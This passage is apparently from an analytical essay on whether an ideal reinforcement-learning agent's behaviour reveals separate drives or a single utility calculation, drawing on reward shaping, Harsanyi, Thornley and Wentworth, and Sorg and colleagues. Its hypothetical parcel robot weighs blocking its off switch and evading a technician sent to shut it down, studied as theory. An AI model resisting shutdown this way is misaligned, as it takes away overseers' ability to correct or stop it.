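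A drive that adds a fixed bonus can leave an agent's choices unchanged in one environment but alter them in another. For behaviour to match in every environment, the added reward has to cancel out over time, whatever the agent does.

### An agent that looks one step ahead

The potential can be any function of the state, so the designer can set it equal to the optimal value V\*(s). The new Q-values are then Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other action by the amount of value lost in choosing it. Klassen points out that every state then has an optimal value of 0. The agent therefore only needs to consider its next reward, because its later rewards have an expected total of 0 if it continues to act well.

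Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the quantity γV\*(s′) − V\*(s) the "opportunity value" of a move. He proved that when a designer adds it to the task's own reward, an agent that considers only the next step can choose as well as one that considers the whole future. This follows directly from the definitions, since the average of the next reward is

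E[R + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)] = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Picking the action with the highest value on the left is therefore the same as picking the action with the highest Q\*.

The parcel robot with time for one preparation can choose in this way. Its optimal value at the start is 4.0, which it achieves by reading the map.

| Action | Expected reward afterwards | Next reward for the one-step agent | Gain over setting off at once |
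|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off at once | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Blocking the off switch | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Charging | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Reading the map | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The one-step agent reads the map without predicting what will happen on the journey. The last column shows the same comparison with a different zero point. Adding 2.0 to every row does not change the order of the actions.

The task's own reward has to remain in the sum. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is at the customer's door, where it can deliver the parcel immediately. Its state has a value of 10, which falls to 0 after the delivery. Delivering gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 and waiting gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the robot delivers. Without the reward of 10, delivering would give −10 and waiting would still give −1, so a robot with only the opportunity values would bring the parcel to the door but never deliver it.

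This one-step agent matches a planner with unlimited foresight, but only because its designer has already put the results of that foresight into the potentials. Laud considers opportunity value impractical because it requires complete and precise knowledge of the value function. A designer with that knowledge could almost compute the best policy directly. Laud presents opportunity value as an ideal that practical shaping rewards should approximate.

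### How strong each drive has to be

The single potential V\* still has to be divided into drives toward staying on, charging and learning the route. These drives can't have fixed strengths, because how much the parcel robot gains from one thing depends on the others. Suppose a depot offers both a charge and a map for a toll equivalent to a reward of 4. Before the toll, a visit would raise the expected reward from 2.0 to 7.2. An ideal optimizer would pay, because the gain of 5.2 exceeds the toll. A robot with fixed drives of 1.6 toward charging and 2.0 toward maps would value the visit at only 3.6 and skip it.

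The strengths can match the calculation if they change with the situation, but many different sets of strengths match it equally well. If the depot's charge is counted first, the charge is credited with 1.6 and the map with 3.6. If the map is counted first, the map is credited with 2.0 and the charge with 3.2. Both pairs add up to 5.2, so the robot pays the toll in either case, and its choice is not evidence for one division over the other. The same is true of different ways to divide the total gain of 7.0 from all three preparations.

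| Way of dividing the gain of 7.0 | Staying on | Charging | Knowing the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on first, then charging, then the map | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| The map first, then charging, then staying on | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Average over all six orders | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The first division makes the robot look mostly curious, while the second gives more than three times as much weight to survival. An engineer could move any amount from one drive to another in any state, and the robot would act the same because the total would stay the same.

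The equivalence can now be stated exactly. Let dᵢ(s, a) be the strength with which drive i favours action a in situation s, and suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest total strength. It makes the same choices as an ideal optimizer if, in every situation and for every action available there,

Σᵢ dᵢ(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − b(s)

Here b(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in that situation, and both agents must break ties in the same way. If b(s) is the value of some default action, such as setting off at once, the total strength toward an action equals its current marginal value, the expected reward it adds at that moment. In Russell and Zimdars's design, the strengths are the modules' Q-values and b(s) is 0. For the one-step agent, b(s) is V\*(s). One of the drives must also include the final reward, or the robot will never hand over the parcel.

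This condition is sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary. Choices depend only on the order of the totals, so doubling every strength would not change them. An observer who sees only choices therefore learns even less about the strengths than the equation implies.

These tendencies can count as drives even if their strengths vary with the situation. A drive, in the sense used here, has a strength that the agent does not recompute from its final goal at each choice, and a strength can vary without being recomputed. For example, a charging module could have a table with one entry for every possible situation and only look up the right one. The entry would be high for an empty battery and a known route, and zero for a cancelled order. An ideal optimizer has unlimited memory, so such tables can be any size.

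### The objection that the equivalence is trivial

A critic could say that such a set of drives is the single calculation in different notation. Any number can be written as a sum, and we learn nothing about 7 by writing it as 3 + 4. Likewise, splitting Q\* into three parts that always add up to Q\* may not describe a different kind of agent.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, favour keeping drives separate. But they accept the mathematical point that having several drives does not by itself conflict with maximizing a single reward, because a fixed function can combine the drives into one number. If the weight of each drive depends on circumstances, a modeller can include those circumstances in the description of the state. For example, a creature that cares more about water on hot days can still be maximizing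 one reward if the state includes the temperature.

However, some sets of drives cannot be combined in this way. Hamidi and Deacon argue that biological drives often act as limits to stay within rather than as quantities to maximize. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but must keep its expected risk of death at or below 5%. Foraging yields 10 units of food with a 10% risk, and hiding yields no food but carries no risk. The best policy is to forage with a probability of one half, which yields 5 units on average with a 5% risk. An agent that maximizes the expected value of a single reward never needs to randomize, because a mixture of two options can't have a higher expected reward than the better option. Strict priorities cause a related problem for designs that add up values. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a low-priority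 task can override a high-priority one if its rewards are large enough.

These cases show that the condition on the strengths is substantial, since many possible sets of drives fail it. But they don't answer the critic, who is talking about the sets that meet it. The critic is right that no choice in any situation could distinguish those sets from the single calculation, which is what the thesis claims.

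Two agents that make the same choices may still differ inside, like a chess program that calculates its moves and one that looks them up. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a method that depends on how an agent is organized inside. The agent learns separate values for specific behaviours, and a user can then hide some of those values from it when it makes decisions. The method would not work on an agent that stored only the totals, because it would have no separate values to hide.

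Suppose one parcel robot calculates its expected reward by multiplying the probabilities of staying on, having enough charge and finding the right route. A second robot looks up the stored strengths of three drives, and the two always make the same choices. An engineer wants both robots to stop reading maps. In the first robot, she fixes the probability of finding the route at 1. The gain from reading a map falls to 0, but the gain from blocking the off switch doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, because the robot now calculates that it will arrive twice as often. In the second robot, she deletes the table for maps, and the strength for blocking the switch stays at 0.5. If blocking the switch carries a penalty of 0.6 and neither robot can charge, only the first robot will block it.

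Internal organization can also affect how easily an agent learns. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the value of positions in a small grid with five fruits. A network learned faster when it was trained to output a separate value for each fruit than when it was trained to output only their sum. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents made of independent modules that each learn to satisfy one need and then compete to choose the next action. It reports that this design seems to make learning more efficient in complex environments. An ideal optimizer has nothing left to learn, so these advantages would not show in its behaviour.

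However, an agent can have separate parts without having separate drives. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that split their reward by size, which helps in games like Pac-Man, where some rewards are about a thousand times larger than others. An engineer could remove one of the resulting components, but a component for small rewards has no particular connection with survival, resources or information. The plural account is true of an agent only if its parts correspond to the convergent subgoals.

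## Where the equivalence fails even for an ideal agent

Besides unlimited memory and computation, the match between one calculation and a well-chosen set of drives assumes a fixed utility function, a shared way of breaking ties, one discount rate, and a common scale on which the agent can compare everything it cares about. An agent could calculate perfectly and still lack one of these, and its behaviour might then reveal more than the parcel robot's does.

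### Survival as a terminal value

Suppose a second parcel robot earns 10 for a delivery, like the original one, and another 1 if it is still on at the end of the day. Both robots are ideal optimizers. After they deliver their parcels, a technician comes to switch them off. The original robot has nothing more to gain, so it is indifferent. The second robot will avoid the technician to earn the extra 1, as long as doing so reduces its reward by less than that.

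Before the delivery, this difference is harder to detect. Blocking the off switch at the start is worth 0.5 to the original robot and 0.7 to the second, because it also raises the second robot's chance of earning the extra 1 from 0.8 to certainty. If blocking carries a penalty of 0.6, only the second robot blocks the switch. But a robot that earned 14 for the delivery and nothing for staying on would also gain 0.7 from blocking, so it would make the same choice. The two explanations predict different behaviour only after the delivery, when staying on no longer helps with anything else. Devaluation tests, which remove the worth of an outcome and check whether the behaviour stops, use the same idea.

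*Instrumental convergence* describes a similar case, a paperclip machine that might hoard its metal. Suppose one unit of metal makes one paperclip, worth 1, and the machine also gets 0.3 for every unit of metal it has left at the end. It will turn all its metal into paperclips, as a machine that valued only paperclips would. But if a fault wastes most of the metal, so that each unit yields only 0.2 paperclips on average, the machine will stop and keep the rest, while one that valued only paperclips would carry on. An observer could therefore work out the 0.3 by varying the waste and seeing when the machine stops.

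Yudkowsky thinks an agent's history could give it an extra term of this kind, and he believes this happened with human curiosity. Before our ancestors evolved the ability to plan, they spent a long time repeating whatever had brought rewards.

These cases limit the thesis without refuting it, because the thesis compares accounts of an agent whose final goal stays the same, and the two robots have different utility functions. The second robot still makes a single calculation, with two terms. However, an observer who does not know the utility function cannot assume that an ideal optimizer's interest in survival is purely instrumental. According to the theorem on shaping rewards, an extra reward is guaranteed to leave optimal behaviour unchanged only if it cancels out over time, and a reward for being on at the end of the day does not cancel out.

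### Ties between equally good actions

Expected utility does not settle an ideal optimizer's choice when several actions tie for the highest expected utility. After the delivery, the original robot gets no more reward whether it stays on or not. Its designer could add a rule to stay on whenever doing so is at least as good as any other option. The robot would then slip away from the technician every time without giving up any expected reward.

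A rule that only breaks ties would hardly ever matter to an agent whose rewards were random numbers from a continuous range, since two different outcomes would almost never have exactly the same value. But ties are common when a goal can be finished or counts only success or failure. A chess program that could follow every line to the end would often find several moves that force a win. It could always pick the one that kept the most pawns and still win every game it could have won.

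In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley describes a test for indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once somebody adds a dollar to it. The same test can distinguish a tie-breaking rule from a terminal value if the technician offers the robot a reward for accepting shutdown.

| Robot after the delivery | No reward | Reward of 0.01 | Reward of 2 |
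|---|---|---|---|
| Values only delivery, breaks ties at random | May do either | Accepts | Accepts |
| Values only delivery, breaks ties toward staying on | Stays on | Accepts | Accepts |
| Also gets 1 for staying on | Stays on | Stays on | Accepts |

If a robot always breaks ties the same way, something besides the delivery reward is affecting its choices, but that need not be a survival drive. A robot that picks the first of the best actions on a list would also stay on every time if staying on were listed first. An observer would have to vary the rooms, the exits and the order of the options to rule this out.

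A designer could also add separate tie-breaking rules for survival, money and information, and later remove one without changing the others. The plural account would then be true of how an ideal optimizer breaks ties. Its behaviour would provide evidence for this, but only through choices that make no difference to its final goal.

### Drives that discount the future differently

The proof that a set of modules can match an ideal optimizer gives every module the same discount rate, but separate drives can have different rates. For example, two drives might value money equally but have discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5, with the agent averaging their evaluations.

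| Payment | Patient drive (0.9) | Impatient drive (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.38 one step later | 1.242 | 0.69 | 0.966 |
| 1 one step later | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.38 two steps later | 1.118 | 0.345 | 0.731 |

The agent takes 1 now over 1.38 one step later, but prefers the 1.38 when both payments are a step further off. If it can choose again after that step has passed, it switches to the 1. Neither drive reverses, since the patient one always favours the 1.38 and the impatient one always favours the 1. The average of the two drives reverses because the impatient drive's evaluations shrink faster with delay, so they have less weight in choices about more distant payments.

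A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent is due to receive 1 at the next step. It would pay 0.02 to exchange this for 1.38 a step later, and once the first step had passed, it would pay another 0.02 to change back. It would then have what it started with, minus the two fees. An agent that foresees the second exchange can refuse the first, but then it has to give up a plan it currently prefers.

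The problem is general. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that if people discount the future at different rates, every efficient way of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time, unless it simply follows one person. Their 2012 lecture slides on the same work, also titled *Collective Dynamic Choice*, include "multiple motives within an agent" among the groups they had in mind. For *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), they ran experiments in which people chose on behalf of a group. Three quarters of the people choosing gave extra weight to the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

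*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proved a related result for reinforcement learning. The paper illustrates it with an agent that either works or plays each day. Work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount rate of 0.9, and play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount rate of 0.5.

- Playing every day has a total value of 1.00.
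- Working every day has a value of 3.00.
- Playing today and working every day from tomorrow has a value of 3.20.
- Playing for two days and then working has a value of 3.18.

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, the worst of the four plans. Foresight does not necessarily help, because if the agent expects to play every day from tomorrow, working today would give it a total of only 0.8, so it may as well play today too.

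Pitis proves that no combined preference can avoid this in general if it is rational at each moment, consistent over time, sensitive to every objective, and indifferent between plans that are equally good for every objective. Suppose two plans are equally good for work but not for play. Then only the play objective can affect the agent's preference between them, so the agent has to discount that preference at the rate for play. In the opposite case, it has to discount at the rate for work. It can do both only if the two rates are equal.

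Letting rewards depend on the past solves this problem. An agent that remembers having played yesterday can stop rewarding itself for playing again. In the example with payments, the agent could start with the two drives' initial weights and multiply one by 0.9 and the other by 0.5 after each step. It would then stick to its decision to wait for the 1.38, and the patient drive would gradually come to dominate. Pitis's method needs only one extra parameter for each objective. Once the state includes this record of the past, a single calculation can produce the same choices.

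Even a reversal, which would rule out one constant discount rate, would not prove that an agent has two drives. A single calculation could produce the same choices between payments by multiplying rewards by 1 now, 0.7 after one step and 0.53 after two, always counting from the present.

### When drives have to add up

Drives with the same discount rate still have to combine somehow. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under certain conditions they can only be added together. His theorem, as Pitis presents it, requires each drive and the agent as a whole to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which are usually given as follows:

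- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third prospect to a gamble between B and that prospect at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

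The theorem also requires the agent to be indifferent between two prospects whenever all its drives are. Its value for any prospect p must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the drives' values:

V(p) = c + Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(p)

The weights are the same in every situation. The agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever all the drives are, so the value it gives a prospect can depend only on the values the drives give it. For each drive, the value of a coin toss between two prospects is the average of their values, and the same must be true for the agent. Only a weighted sum of the drives' values, plus a constant, meets this condition in every case.

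For example, suppose an agent tries to balance safety and wealth by scoring each outcome at the lower of its safety and wealth values. It can have full safety and no wealth (1 and 0), full wealth and no safety (0 and 1), or half of each. A coin toss between the first two options gives each drive an expected value of 0.5, the same as the third option, so both drives are indifferent. But the agent scores the third option at 0.5 and either result of the toss at 0, so it prefers the third option, which breaks the condition about indifference.

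Harsanyi's theorem supports the thesis, because drives that meet its conditions amount to a single utility function. Pitis points out that the theorem also assumes the same probabilities for all the drives. Suppose a bet would fully satisfy one drive if it rains and the other if it doesn't, while a safe option gives each drive 0.6 for certain. If each drive has its own forecast, with a 0.9 chance of the weather that suits it, the bet is worth 0.9 for each drive and beats the safe option for both. But if the agent weights the drives equally, the bet is worth a total of 1 on any single forecast, while the safe option is worth 1.2. An ideal optimizer has one set of beliefs, so this exception does not apply to it. The theorem's assumption of completeness is more disputed.

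### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that chooses a pizza and changes its order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will not exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, but they would exchange either for a pizza with both toppings. The committee's trades never lead back to the pizza it started with, so nobody can repeatedly charge it for going in a circle.

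A robot could work the same way if one part scored only safety, another scored only power, and either could veto a move that lowered its score. Say a shelter offers 9 units of safety and 2 of power, while a power station offers 3 of safety and 8 of power. Moving in either direction lowers one score, so the robot stays wherever it already is. If moving itself doesn't affect utility, a robot with a single utility function for places would stay put in both cases only if it were indifferent between them. Raising the shelter's power from 2 to 4 would then make it leave the station. The robot with vetoes would still stay, because its power would fall from 8 to 4.

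Thornley calls this kind of relation a preferential gap. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, even with a dollar added to the egg. Expected utility theory rules out such gaps because they violate completeness. So an ideal optimizer with a single utility function for places could not match the robot with vetoes.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. He also gives the example of financial markets, where trading depends on which traders have become rich, so two markets facing the same prices can hold different portfolios. Wentworth suggested that people may also be better described as committees than as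 single utility maximizers.

However, having preferential gaps does not prove that an agent has separate parts. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post by Wentworth and David Lorell, Thornley describes someone who compares careers by how much love and money they bring but has no exact exchange rate between the two. The weight on love can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on money. One career scores 10 for money and nothing for love, and another scores the reverse. Raising the first career's money score to 11 does not settle the choice, because that career comes out ahead by 6.6 to 4 when the weight on love is 0.4 and behind by 4.4 to 6 when it is 0.6. This person could have a single procedure for comparing careers and still show the same gaps as a committee.

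### Whether the members would merge

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. In the 2023 post *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that a committee's members would do better by making a contract that gives them a common ranking.

In their example, David's utilities are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom, while John's are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The two men can agree that each will sometimes give up his veto, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. Suppose this moves a probability of 0.1 from mushroom to anchovy and another 0.1 from anchovy to pepperoni. Pepperoni is then 0.1 more likely and mushroom 0.1 less likely, so each man's expected utility rises by 0.1.

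Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees have an incentive to keep making such contracts until they act like a single utility maximizer. They acknowledge several problems with the argument. It assumes that a committee's members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign a contract. It also requires the members to agree about which offers are likely, and the value of a pizza may change as trading time runs out.

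Thornley replied that a committee can avoid these missed opportunities without giving up its gaps. It can follow his Caprice Rule, which rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and allows any other sequence. If the committee knows it can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule forbids it to stay with mushroom, so the contract offers no further gain.

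Wentworth objected that a committee usually does not know which trades it will be able to make. Thornley answered that the committee can treat an uncertain series of trades as a lottery and compare it with the alternatives. Suppose the committee has mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, with an even chance of a later offer of pepperoni. Another commenter argued that refusing the trade is a mistake, because accepting can never lead to anything the committee likes less than mushroom and may lead to something it likes more. Thornley thinks this standard is too strong. It would require someone torn between being an accountant and being a musician to give up a guaranteed accounting career for a gamble that will almost certainly make her a musician, just because the gamble also has a small chance of the accounting career with an extra dollar of salary. He argues that the standard would also lead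 to circular preferences.

Thornley's rule answers the original pizza example if the committee knows what offers are coming. If it doesn't know, the answer depends on whether a rational agent may have gaps between lotteries as well as between outcomes, and nobody in the exchange proved that gaps between lotteries are irrational.

### Avoiding losses and maximizing utility

The argument about committees is part of a larger dispute over coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid needless losses. Thornley traces the version common in AI safety to a 2007 paper by Omohundro and argues that it overlooks completeness. He examined the theorems that writers usually cite and found that none of them establishes the claim. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it maximizes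 expected utility, but not that breaking an axiom leads to a loss. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up, states the claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

Other arguments for the axioms describe money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent worse off. Someone with a gap between the egg and the album might trade the egg for the album, then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has lost a dollar even though neither trade went against her preferences. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. This policy would stop her from making the second trade, and he shows that an agent that knows what trades are coming can always follow it without acting against its preferences.

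In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) rejects this kind of solution. Once she has the album, the egg she gave up is a sunk cost, and he thinks her choice should depend only on what she can still get. He therefore defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, though he accepts that this money pump does not force a loss, since she could rationally keep the album. He and Thornley disagree mainly about whether the past may affect a present choice. Thornley's policy seems reasonable as a plan for avoiding losses, but it requires an agent to treat identical options differently depending on how it reached them.

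In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is to predict behaviour. But he rejects the wider argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore maximize expected utility. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however small, but this is not a guaranteed loss. Removing every exploitable preference also has drawbacks, and the benefits may be slight if nobody can exploit the agent. Bales notes that many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

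Whether an ideal agent's behaviour could reveal several drives therefore depends largely on what "ideal" means. If it means maximizing expected utility, as it does in the thesis, an agent with preferential gaps is not ideal. One calculation and a suitable set of drives then predict the same choices for any given utility function, discount rate and way of breaking ties. If an ideal agent only has to avoid sure losses, the robot with vetoes may be ideal. Its refusal to leave the power station, even for a better-powered shelter, would then be evidence against a single scale of value.

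## How limits on planning and learning make drives real

An ideal optimizer can work out the value of a charged battery from scratch before every choice. Real agents lack the time, memory or knowledge to finish that calculation, so they rely on stored estimates of what is usually useful. These estimates can be too high or too low for a particular situation, and the error then changes what the agent does. This is easy to see in board games where perfect play is known.

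### Chess with and without a perfect evaluation

From any chess position, perfect play by both sides leads to a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) pointed out that a machine could therefore play perfectly with a function that takes only three values: +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. The machine would score the position after each legal move and choose a move with the highest score. By 1950, a machine already used such a function to play perfectly at Nim, a simpler game in which players take matches from piles.

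Chess programs can now play some endings perfectly by consulting an endgame tablebase, a database that lists the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program that uses one doesn't need to score pawns or mobility separately in those positions. An extra pawn matters only if it changes the result, and all winning positions count the same, whether White is a queen ahead or only a pawn. Shannon noted that for a player of unlimited intellect, the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate on the next move. Two such players would look briefly at the board, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

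This is out of reach for the whole game. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines of play from the starting position, so a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A "dictionary" with the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries. He proposed instead that the machine look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula such as

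f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The first six are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w is for weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated), and m is for legal moves.

The final goal is still checkmate, but pawns and mobility now have scores of their own. A pawn is worth as much as ten extra legal moves in every position, whether or not it helps to win. Suppose White can give up a pawn and force checkmate six moves later. A program that looks two moves ahead finds only the loss of the pawn, so it will keep the pawn unless giving it up gains more than ten legal moves. A program that searched all the way to checkmate would give up the pawn. The first program therefore has a drive to keep pawns, meaning a tendency whose strength it does not recompute from the final goal. Shannon expected such errors because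 he thought particular positions could probably contradict any principle of chess.

The choice of terms also matters for a program like this. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* counts fifteen features that Shannon wanted the machine to evaluate and suggests reducing them to three: material, structure and function. The parcel robot's gain of 7.0 could be divided among its drives in many ways without affecting its choices, because the total was always right. An approximate chess formula is wrong in some positions, and a three-term formula will be wrong in different positions from a fifteen-term one. The two programs will then choose different moves, so an observer can learn something about how each is built.

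This evidence becomes harder to find as play improves. In *Instrumental convergence*, Yudkowsky imagines somebody who notices that a modern chess program protects its pawns more often than the aim of checkmate would justify. That person would know how to choose better moves than the program, which no unaided human can do. A tablebase removes this limit on human observers in the endings it covers, because anyone can use it to compare a program's moves with perfect play. A habit of keeping pawns when doing so throws away a win would then be easy to spot.

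Shannon's weights were rough guesses, but a program can also learn its weights, as Hibbard's Othello program did. A feature with no effect on winning would end up with a weight of zero. The program learned to value having more moves than its opponent, and it often left people with only one or two legal moves. Keeping one's options open is close to what the unified account calls power, so something like a drive toward power was an actual term in the program's evaluation. Limits on planning can therefore make a single general drive real, as well as several specific ones.

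### A forager that plans a few steps ahead

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether a designer should ever give an agent a reward that differs from what the designer wants. They ran five experiments on agents with different limitations, each comparing an agent rewarded only for the designer's goal with an otherwise identical agent that could also receive an added reward.

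In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives in a grid of nine squares, divided by walls into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird knows where the worm is, learns from experience where its moves lead, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If several actions look equally good, it picks one at random.

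From some squares, the bird needs to plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. If it plans only three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, every move has the same forecast of no reward, so it wanders about at random. The researchers therefore added a reward for actions the bird had not tried recently:

1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took on the previous step earns nothing, one from two steps ago earns 0.5, and one from twenty steps ago earns 0.95. A bird with this reward searches the corridors more systematically, even when the worm is beyond its planning horizon.

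For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination of weights on eating and on neglected actions, then tested it in 200 runs of 200,000 steps each. At depth 0, the added reward for neglected actions made no difference, because a bird that does not plan acts at random whatever its rewards are. At intermediate depths, it helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the added reward did at least as well as a bird without it that planned two steps further ahead. At depth 8 or more, where planning is complete, the added reward gave no benefit.

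The added reward could still change the behaviour of a bird that plans perfectly. It is not potential-based, so it does not cancel out over time, and with a large enough weight it could send the bird into a neglected corridor instead of toward the worm. But the experiment shows that a perfect planner gains nothing from such a drive, so a good designer would have no reason to build it in.

### Limits that longer planning does not cure

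The second experiment uses the same corridors, but the bird can now detect the worm only when they are on the same square. The bird plans without any limit on depth, but it treats its current observations as a complete description of the situation, so it cannot take into account which corridors it has already checked.

| Average worms eaten per step | Hidden worm | Dark room | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|
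| Random behaviour | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best added reward | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent for comparison | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Over 200,000 steps, the bird rewarded only for eating got fewer than two worms on average, while the bird also rewarded for trying long-neglected actions got about 14,900. An unbounded agent, which kept track of where the worm could be, got about 23,000. The best weights were 0.989 on neglected actions and 0.147 on eating, so the second bird had a stronger incentive to try a long-neglected action than to eat, which was what its designer wanted.

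*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports nearly the same test and explains why the bird without the added reward did worse than random behaviour. Its model wrongly predicted food in places where it had found food before, so it got stuck. In lives of 10,000 steps, it ate 1.1 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for random behaviour and 408.7 with the best added reward. The bird in the longer test ate barely more than 1.1 worms, so in both tests it seems to have found one or two worms early and then almost none.

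To solve this problem, the bird needs a reward that permanently changes what it tries to do. A potential-based reward on what the bird observes would not have worked, because the bird already plans without limit inside its model, and such rewards cancel out there even though the model is wrong. Singh and colleagues point out that leaving the best policy unchanged is of limited use when an agent's limitations prevent it from reaching that policy.

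In Sorg and colleagues' third and fourth experiments, the bird's model is wrong about part of its surroundings. In the third, the grid includes a dark room covering two squares that the bird cannot tell apart. A bird rewarded only for eating keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the fourth, a giant fan nearly always blows the bird away from the worm, and the bird keeps trying to push past it. In both experiments, the best added rewards penalize the bird for going where its model has been making errors and give it a small bonus for actions it has rarely tried. With these rewards, the bird takes the longer way round.

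The researchers had optimized the rewards separately for the two environments, but the rewards for one also worked well in the other. The rewards from the fourth experiment scored 0.0896 in the dark room, and those from the third scored 0.0782 in the wind. A rounded version, with weights of 0.25 on eating, −1 on model errors and 0.05 on rarely tried actions, also came close to the best score in both. Avoiding places it understood poorly helped the bird in both environments, so it could benefit from a fixed tendency to do this without knowing which environment it was in.

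The fifth experiment used a standard problem that the researchers had not designed. A program learns to swing a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line, and it has to estimate values by dividing the arm's possible positions and speeds into coarse bins. Rewarding the program for the height of the tip sped up learning at every resolution except the coarsest. From many starting points, improving the reward helped more than refining the bins.

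These results show that added drives can make up for several kinds of limitation, but not how often they will. Sorg and colleagues built the first four environments to expose particular weaknesses and chose rewards they expected to help. Their search also always included rewarding only the designer's goal, so the best reward it found could hardly do worse than that.

### Why a drive's strength depends on the agent's errors

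Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that unbounded agents never benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. This is plausible because, by their definition, an unbounded agent can be designed to follow any rule that links past experience to actions. If the designer can already choose the best such rule, changing the reward cannot lead to a better one.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had proved a similar result for a simpler case in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). They asked why people enjoy things like food and sex instead of just wanting as many descendants as possible. Their answer was that evolution can easily change how much people like something, but cannot easily give them accurate knowledge of its effects. For example, small mutations can make people like carrots slightly more or less, and natural selection will favour whatever works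 best, but it would be much harder for evolution to build in an understanding of vitamin A.

In their model, an agent makes one decision, such as whether to eat something risky. Eating leads to success (surviving to reproduce) with probability p, and refusing leads to success with probability q. The agent has only imperfect information about these probabilities. Let Δ be the true difference p − q and let δ be the agent's estimate of it. If success has a utility of 1 and the act of eating has a utility of y, the agent eats whenever δ + y is greater than 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y satisfies

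E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

In other words, when the agent is undecided, the two options should be equally good on average. An agent that interprets its information correctly meets this condition with y = 0, so it should value only success. An agent that makes mistakes generally needs some other value of y, though its mistakes could happen to cancel out at the point where it is undecided.

In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent knows it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the agent's estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent has to treat all its information the same way, so it cannot learn to ignore this useless estimate. The best value of y is then 1/3. The probabilities of success with and without this taste for eating are as follows.

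| Agent | Values only success | Also has a taste for eating worth 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a useless estimate of q | 0.500 | 0.525 |
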